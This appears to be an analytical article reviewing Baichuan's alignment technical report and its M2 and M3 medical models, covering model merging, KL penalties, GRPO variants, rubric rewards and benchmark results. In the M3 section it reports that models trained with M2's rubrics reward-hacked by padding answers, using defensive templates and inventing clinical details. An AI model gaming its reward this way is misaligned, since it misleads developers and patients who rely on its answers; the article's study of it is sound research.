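Baichuan tried three merging methods. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, and 1.2 and 1.4 in two fine-tuned versions. Linear merging averages the two versions to get 1.3. Task Arithmetic adds both changes to the base value, which at full strength gives 1.6. Model Stock moves the average back towards the base model, further if the versions changed in very different directions, so here it would give a value between 1.0 and 1.3.

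According to the team, Model Stock did best overall, and the merged models were usually more balanced across fields. The report gives no scores for the merged models or the models they were made from, so "more balanced" could mean that a merged model nearly matched the best version in every field, or that it fell well below the best version in each.

During reinforcement learning, developers often also train the model to imitate SFT examples so that it keeps its earlier skills. But Baichuan started this stage with a merged model, which no single SFT run had produced, and more imitation would pull it back towards an ordinary SFT model. Baichuan therefore replaced the imitation term with a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its merged starting point on the SFT data.

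### The two KL terms

The resulting objective has a KL term for the answers the model writes and another for the SFT data. As printed, it is:

E[r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + γ KL_SFT(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is its starting point, and β and γ are weights. Training maximises this objective, so if γ is positive, the plus sign would reward the model for drifting away from its starting point on the SFT data. The term needs a minus sign to penalise that drift. The mistake probably comes from the InstructGPT formula, where the last term is the log-probability of ordinary text, which training should raise.

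Computing KL exactly means comparing two models over the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, at every position. Most developers instead use only the token the model sampled. The simplest estimate, K1, is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. If these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, K1 is −0.69, although true KL can't be negative. K3, the estimate in DeepSeekMath, is 0.31 in this case and is never negative.

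Lin and colleagues take the reference model's 500 most likely tokens, normalise both models' probabilities over them, and apply the standard KL formula. This uses far more information than an estimate from a single token. The result also can't be negative if "normalise" means that each model's probabilities over those tokens sum to one.

Baichuan's KL figure misses any probability that moves outside the 500 tokens, though. Suppose the reference model gives those tokens 99% of its probability, and training reduces their share to 70% without changing their relative probabilities. Baichuan's figure is then zero, while the true KL is at least 0.78. The penalty is partly meant to stop the model drifting into odd text, and some of that drift could involve tokens to which the reference model gives very little probability.

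In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) designed a similar estimate that avoids this. For the direction of KL that Baichuan uses, they select the tokens that are most likely under the model being trained and add a sampled correction for all the others. Their experiments also suggest that omitting the other tokens need not hurt performance much. On questions that required a search engine, a version that measured KL in the opposite direction averaged 42.2% with 32 tokens and no correction, compared with 42.3% with the correction and 34.8% for K3.

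The results also depend on where the penalty enters the calculation. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, with K1 or K3 in either the reward or the loss. Only K1 in the reward pushed the weights in the correct direction on average, and the resulting models did better on mathematics and on unfamiliar science questions. K3 in the reward made training collapse. K3 in the loss, the usual choice for GRPO, was biased but stable.

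Baichuan kept a KL term in the reward, as PPO does. The K1 result that makes this look like the safer choice doesn't carry over to a 500-token estimate. K1 can penalise the token the model picks because its value depends on that token, whereas the 500-token estimate is the same whichever token comes next. As a reward, the estimate discourages only the earlier choices that led to a point where the two models disagree. Under the general formula that Shah and colleagues use, the gradient is correct only if the estimate is also in the loss. Baichuan's description is too brief to tell whether the team put it there for the model's own answers.

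### What changed in Baichuan-M2 and M3

When Baichuan turned to medicine, it kept reinforcement learning but moved to what it calls a verifier system. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model, built on an Alibaba base model and trained in three stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage used questions with checkable answers, the second used open medical questions, and the third used conversations with a simulated patient.

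For the open questions, one model writes a rubric for each prompt, with criteria such as diagnostic accuracy or clear communication, and another checks the answer against every criterion. In a test on 100 cases, the generated criteria matched those chosen by medical experts 92.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 judged the matches, which required only that two criteria address the same dimension.

M2's version of GRPO reverses much of the 2024 method. The team dropped the KL penalty because it limited the growth of rewards and required a reference model. To avoid the difficulty bias, the team subtracted the group average from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. It also divided each answer's loss by a fixed maximum length instead of the answer's own length, and raised the upper clipping limit so that the model would keep exploring.

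Rubrics encouraged the model to cover everything, so the team added a bonus of 4/√length for concise answers. An answer of 400 tokens earns 0.2 and one of 1,600 earns 0.1, on top of a rubric score between 0 and 1. Only good answers in good groups qualify, but the threshold is unclear. The report's text refers to the 80th percentile, while its formula computes the 20th, which would exclude only the worst fifth.

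The next paper, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), reports that M2's method was highly susceptible to reward hacking. Models wrote at length, used defensive templates and invented clinical details. The rubrics had depended only on the question, which made them predictable. For M3, the team adds criteria that target faults in the model's recent answers, has experts check them, and removes each criterion when the fault disappears.

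The M3 team also distrusts a single reward model because it has trouble separating good professional conduct from factual accuracy and may reward a fluent but false answer. M3's training therefore includes a separate fact verifier, which splits an answer into individual claims and searches medical sources for evidence on each. To save time, the verifier reuses earlier results for similar claims, though the team acknowledges that this can confuse claims that differ only slightly in dosage.

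The published formula still combines the two signals into one total. The penalty for unsupported claims is close to zero when the rubric score is below 0.75 and close to full strength above 0.95, so that the model learns to reason before it has to avoid such claims. As a result, a model that can't reduce its errors can get a higher total by writing a less complete answer. For example, if a fifth of an answer's claims, weighted by importance, fail the check, the total is about 0.78 at a rubric score of 0.80 but 0.72 at a rubric score of 0.90.

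For long consultations, the team replaced plain GRPO with SPAR. GRPO gives every part of a conversation the same advantage, so one repeated question can lower the advantage of every exchange in an otherwise good consultation. SPAR multiplies the reward for a faulty exchange by a penalty factor, subtracts the group's unpenalised average and divides by the standard deviation. If a consultation earns 0.8, the group averages 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the sound exchanges get an advantage of +0.5, while a repeated question with a penalty factor of 0.1 gets −3.1. M2 had dropped the division by the standard deviation, but the team relies on it in SPAR to make minor faults count more as the scores in a group converge.

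M3 also uses a new method to address the seesaw effect. The team trains separate experts in clinical inquiry, health advice and general skills, then trains a single student model on their answers instead of merging their weights. The student then trains on its own outputs, with rewards for the task and a KL penalty that pulls it towards the experts.

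## The reported results and what they support

The scores in the Baichuan Alignment Technical Report date from October 2024 or earlier. Newer models have since overtaken all three of Baichuan's, and the best now score close to the maximum on most of these benchmarks. Alibaba was ahead on some of them even before the report appeared. In September 2024, its Qwen team published scores of 81.2 on Arena-Hard and 83.1 on MATH for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared with 75.1 and 69.1 for Baichuan's Qwen2-Nova-72B. Baichuan's results are still useful as evidence about whether its methods worked.

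### Pass rates for Baichuan-Instruct

Baichuan measured its internal model's pass rate, the share of test answers that met every evaluation criterion. Outside product experts judged whether each answer showed an understanding of the request, was factually correct, read well and was safe. Lin and colleagues report that the pass rate rose by 28 percentage points in mathematics, 25 in knowledge questions, 23 in reasoning, 21 in code and 20 in instruction following. It rose by 18 points in information processing, role play and creative writing, and by 17 in function calls, in which the model uses a tool for part of a task.

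This test comes closest to what Baichuan's users would notice, but the report gives no starting values, so mathematics could have gone from 20% to 48% or from 65% to 93%. It gives no sample sizes either. With 100 prompts per skill, the margin of error on a gain of 20 points would be roughly ten points either way, and the order of the nine skills would mean very little. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain gains this large in all nine skills. But Lin and colleagues don't say whether the experts knew which version had written an answer, and experts who knew might have marked the new answers more generously.

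Lin and colleagues also attribute individual gains to specific changes. For example, they credit the improvement in mathematics largely to wider topic coverage and more fully worked solutions. These explanations are plausible, but the team reports no experiment that removes one change and keeps the others.

### The Nova models against the official assistants

The table compares each Nova model with the official assistant built on the same base model. A dash means that Baichuan gives no score.

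| Benchmark | Tests | Scored by | Qwen2-72B: Alibaba → Nova | Llama-3-70B: Meta → Nova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | Difficult user requests | Model judge | 48.1 → 75.1 | 46.6 → 74.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General requests | Model judge | – | 34.4 → 56.9 |
| MT-Bench (out of 100) | Conversation | Model judge | 91.2 → 92.3 | 89.8 → 88.1 |
| FollowBench | Instructions with constraints | Model judge and rules | 80.0 → 81.6 | – |
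| IFEval | Instructions a program can check | Program | 77.6 → 80.6 | – |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Reference answers | 59.7 → 69.1 | – |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | Reference answers | 80.9 → 86.4 | – |
| HumanEval | Short programs | Running the code | 86.0 → 86.6 | – |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Reference answers | – | 29 → 34 |
| MixEval-Hard | Hard questions from many tests | Reference answers | – | 55.9 → 58.1 |

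Some of the smaller gains may be noise. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the Qwen2 gain is one more solved problem. The IFEval gain is about 16 of 541 prompts, which chance could also produce.

Baichuan tested the two models on different benchmarks, with only Arena-Hard and MT-Bench in common, and doesn't explain why. The models made similar gains on Arena-Hard, of 27.0 and 27.9 points, but on MT-Bench one rose by about a point and the other fell by nearly two. The evidence that the methods transfer between base models therefore depends heavily on Arena-Hard. Llama3-PBM-Nova may also have improved at code or competition mathematics, but the report has no figures for either.

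### Three benchmarks built in-house

Baichuan-Instruct doesn't appear in the public benchmark results. Lin and colleagues compare it with other companies' models only on CFBench, SysBench and FB-Bench, which researchers at Baichuan and Peking University built, with considerable overlap between the teams. All three use GPT-4o as the judge and give it a checklist for each answer, which leaves less room for general impressions than asking which answer is better.

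CFBench (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a model follows constraints. It contains 1,000 Chinese prompts with an average of about four constraints each, covering such things as content, length, style and format. The overall priority score is the share of prompts on which the model meets all the primary requirements and more than 60% of the secondary ones. For a prompt with two primary and three secondary requirements, an answer passes only if it meets both primary ones and at least two of the secondary ones.

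Baichuan-Instruct scored 0.695, fifth of eight models, behind GPT-4o (0.735), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V2. On the harder half of the prompts it came third, with 0.541. But its overall score doesn't match its scores on the two halves. Each half contains 500 prompts, so the overall score should be the average of the two, as it is for the other seven models. Baichuan-Instruct's average is 0.6925, which would put it sixth, just behind Zhipu's GLM-4. A score of 0.541 also corresponds to 270.5 prompts out of 500. Perhaps the team averaged several runs or mixed up figures from different ones. Third and sixth place are only about a dozen prompts apart, so the exact rank matters little. In their revised paper, Zhang and colleagues report a score of 0.783 for DeepSeek-R1.

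*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a model follows its system message throughout a conversation. It has 500 system messages, each with five turns of conversation. In about a fifth of the turns, the user asks for something that conflicts with the system message, and the model should decline or ignore the request. Baichuan-Instruct met 80.8% of the constraints and ranked third of the ten models in the table, behind GPT-4o (87.1%) and Claude 3 Opus (85.0%). The table omits GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 86.5% in the SysBench paper and would have moved Baichuan-Instruct to fourth.

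That score is the most lenient of the benchmark's three. The strictest counts how many turns in a row, from the start, satisfy every constraint. A model that first fails in the third of five turns gets two out of five, even if it satisfies every constraint in the last two. GPT-4o drops to 54.4% on this measure and Qwen2-72B-Instruct to 41.6%. The Baichuan Alignment Technical Report doesn't give Baichuan-Instruct's score on this measure, although a business building a product on the model would probably care about that score most.

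*FB-Bench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) contains 591 Chinese conversations in which the user gives feedback on an answer from the model. In the error correction part, the earlier answer is wrong or poor. In one example, the user asks how long a monkey needs to climb a 20-metre tree if it climbs three metres a minute and slips back two. The model answers 20 minutes, and the user asks whether the monkey would still slip after reaching the top. The model should then correct its answer to 18. In the response maintenance part, the earlier answer is good, and the model should keep it when the user challenges it, sometimes with false information or invented credentials.

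Baichuan-Instruct scored 65.7 on error correction and 57.3 on response maintenance, which tests whether a model resists misleading feedback. Its average of 61.5 ranked third of ten models, behind Baidu's ERNIE-4 and GPT-4o. All ten scored higher on error correction than on response maintenance. The gap was widest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 73.9 and 46.3. Lin and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions is fairly easy, but that a model that follows them too readily will give up a correct answer when a user objects.

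This explanation is reasonable, though part of the gap may come from the scoring. Error correction allows partial credit, but the formula for response maintenance gives no credit unless the answer meets every criterion. (In the text beside the formula, however, any one criterion is enough.) The pattern also didn't hold in a later revision with 27 models, where Li and colleagues found most models about equally good at both tasks and some open models clearly better at holding their position.

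Baichuan had some advantage on its own tests. All three benchmarks and the training data draw on logs of real conversations, and the team adapted CFBench's method of classifying constraints to write training prompts. It also used CFBench and SysBench to compare reinforcement learning methods. Given these advantages, a rank between third and sixth suggests that the model is competitive but not outstanding.

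### The argument from the scores

Lin and colleagues conclude that their pipeline is effective and that it works on different base models. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Each Nova model shares a base model with an official assistant, so differences between the two come from post-training.
2. The benchmarks measure what users want.
3. Nothing besides Baichuan's pipeline explains the higher scores.

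If all three hold, the pipeline works, and its success with both Qwen2 and Llama 3 shows that it transfers.

### What a shared base model controls for

Using the same base model is a good design because it removes the effect of pre-training. It is hard to tell how much Alibaba's post-training contributed to Qwen2.5's higher scores, because the company also increased its pre-training data from 7 trillion to as much as 18 trillion tokens.

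But post-training can bring in a lot of outside ability too. The report identifies the language models that helped prepare the training data only as "advanced LLMs". If they were stronger than the official assistants, the Nova models may have improved mainly by imitating them. Baichuan could fairly reply that the choice of helper models is part of the pipeline. That answers the objection for the pipeline as a whole, but it is less help to a developer who wants to copy the published steps and has only weaker models to write the data.

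Beating an official assistant is also easier than it sounds. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE, and preference data that it released. It reported a score of 85 on Arena-Hard, while Meta's own Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scores 55.7 in Qwen's table. Other methods can evidently produce a gain of nearly 30 points on this benchmark, so Baichuan's gain is good evidence for reinforcement learning on preferences but weaker evidence for the choices specific to its pipeline.

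### Model judges and user preferences

The three largest gains in the table, of 22 to 28 points, are all on tests where a language model picks the better answer, and no other gain exceeds ten points. Baichuan also used model judges throughout its data preparation, and it based the method behind its prompt filter, Quality-7B, on Arena-Hard. The training may therefore have taught the Nova models to produce answers that such judges rate highly, as well as answers that users like. If a GPT-4 model helped write the training data, which Baichuan neither confirms nor denies, a GPT-4 judge might also favour answers that resemble its own.

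The judges' preference for long answers probably can't explain the AlpacaEval result. Baichuan's scores of 34.4 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 55.0 for GPT-4-Turbo match the length-controlled column published by Zheng and colleagues, not the raw one, so the Nova score of 56.9 is presumably length-controlled too. Llama3-PBM-Nova also lost ground on MT-Bench, which uses a model judge as well. People ranked most of the preference data, and human experts judged the internal test, though that test was of a different model.

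MATH and BBH have fixed answers, so gains on them could be further evidence of improvement, but the MATH gain depends on which baseline is right. Baichuan reports a score of 59.7 for Qwen2-72B-Instruct, while *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) reports 69.0, a figure Qwen repeated in September. Nova's 69.1 is almost no gain over 69.0. The lower number may come from an earlier announcement or from different test settings. The BBH gain of 5.5 points is respectable but far below 27.

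The public benchmarks are also almost entirely in English, whereas most of Baichuan's annotated data is in Chinese. Alibaba had published a score for Qwen2-72B-Instruct on AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well answers suit users. Baichuan doesn't report an AlignBench score for Qwen2-Nova, so the comparison leaves out Chinese, the language that matters most to Baichuan's customers.

### Other explanations for the gains

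Baseline scores also vary on other tests. Baichuan reports an Arena-Hard score of 59.9 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in one table and 55.7 in another. It reports 46.6 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but Zheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Baichuan report, reported 41.1. These differences are much smaller than the Nova gains, and using the lower Llama 3 score would make Baichuan's improvement larger.

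The GPQA scores are harder to interpret. Alibaba reports 41.9 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, well above the 34 that Baichuan reports for its own improved version. However, Baichuan's figure for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is also about 11 points below Alibaba's. Baichuan probably used a harder set-up for every model, in which case the five-point gain could be real.

Lin and colleagues never state whether PAS was on when the Nova models were tested on these benchmarks. If it was, the comparison was between two models working together and one working alone. The earlier PAS experiments give a rough idea of the possible effect. Adding PAS to the official assistants raised Arena-Hard scores by 4.1 points for Qwen2 and 9.2 for Llama 3, and Llama 3's length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 6.1. These increases are between a seventh and a third of the corresponding Nova gains. The larger PAS model might have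 contributed more, but it is unlikely to have accounted for most of the improvement.

Leaks of test questions into the training data are harder to rule out. Many training prompts came from open datasets and the web, which can contain benchmark questions, and the report describes no check for them. A leak would raise scores most on tests with fixed answers, where the Nova gains are mostly small.

The report gives a numerical comparison of only two parts of the pipeline, GRPO and PPO. It has no full ablation, so a reader can't tell whether the large gains came from data selection, SFT, reinforcement learning or model merging. One or two steps may have produced nearly all of the gains.

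The two Nova models may not have gone through the same pipeline. The model card for the released weights, PKU-Baichuan-MLSystemLab's *Llama3-PBM-Nova-70B*, describes open-source data that the team deduplicated, filtered and extended with synthetic examples, followed by SFT and RLHF. It doesn't mention PAS, model merging or the company's own user data. The card is short and may leave things out. But if Llama3-PBM-Nova went through a reduced version of the pipeline, its results can't show that the full version transfers to Llama 3. They would show that mostly public data was enough for a large gain on Arena-Hard, which is arguably more useful for outsiders to know.

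The code on the model card runs only the weights, so outsiders could repeat the tests without PAS. Demand for the model seems low, as Hugging Face has listed as few as five downloads in a month.

### The missing safety results

Baichuan didn't publish the safety scores from the annotators or the outside experts, and the pass rate can't replace them. Suppose 50 of 100 answers passed before the changes and 70 afterwards, while the number of unsafe answers rose from two to five. The pass rate would be 20 points higher even though safety had declined.

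The in-house benchmarks could have filled part of the gap. FB-Bench includes requests that cross ethical lines. SysBench separates out turns in which a user's request conflicts with the system message, a situation that attackers exploit. Qwen2-72B-Instruct fully complied with the system message on 52.6% of those turns and 67.4% of ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues give no separate results for Baichuan-Instruct on either the unethical requests or the conflicting turns. Alibaba's Qwen2 report, published three months earlier, lists multilingual safety assessments and red teaming (testers trying to provoke harmful answers) among its evaluations.

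Other Chinese developers also published little. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its AI Safety Index and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. The two Chinese companies in the index, DeepSeek and Zhipu, received the lowest overall grade, an F. The institute cautioned that its criteria reward voluntary disclosure, which is less customary among Chinese companies, and that China already regulates AI by law. Providers of public chatbots in China have to test refusals before they file with the authorities, so Baichuan may well have had safety results in 2024 that only the regulator saw.
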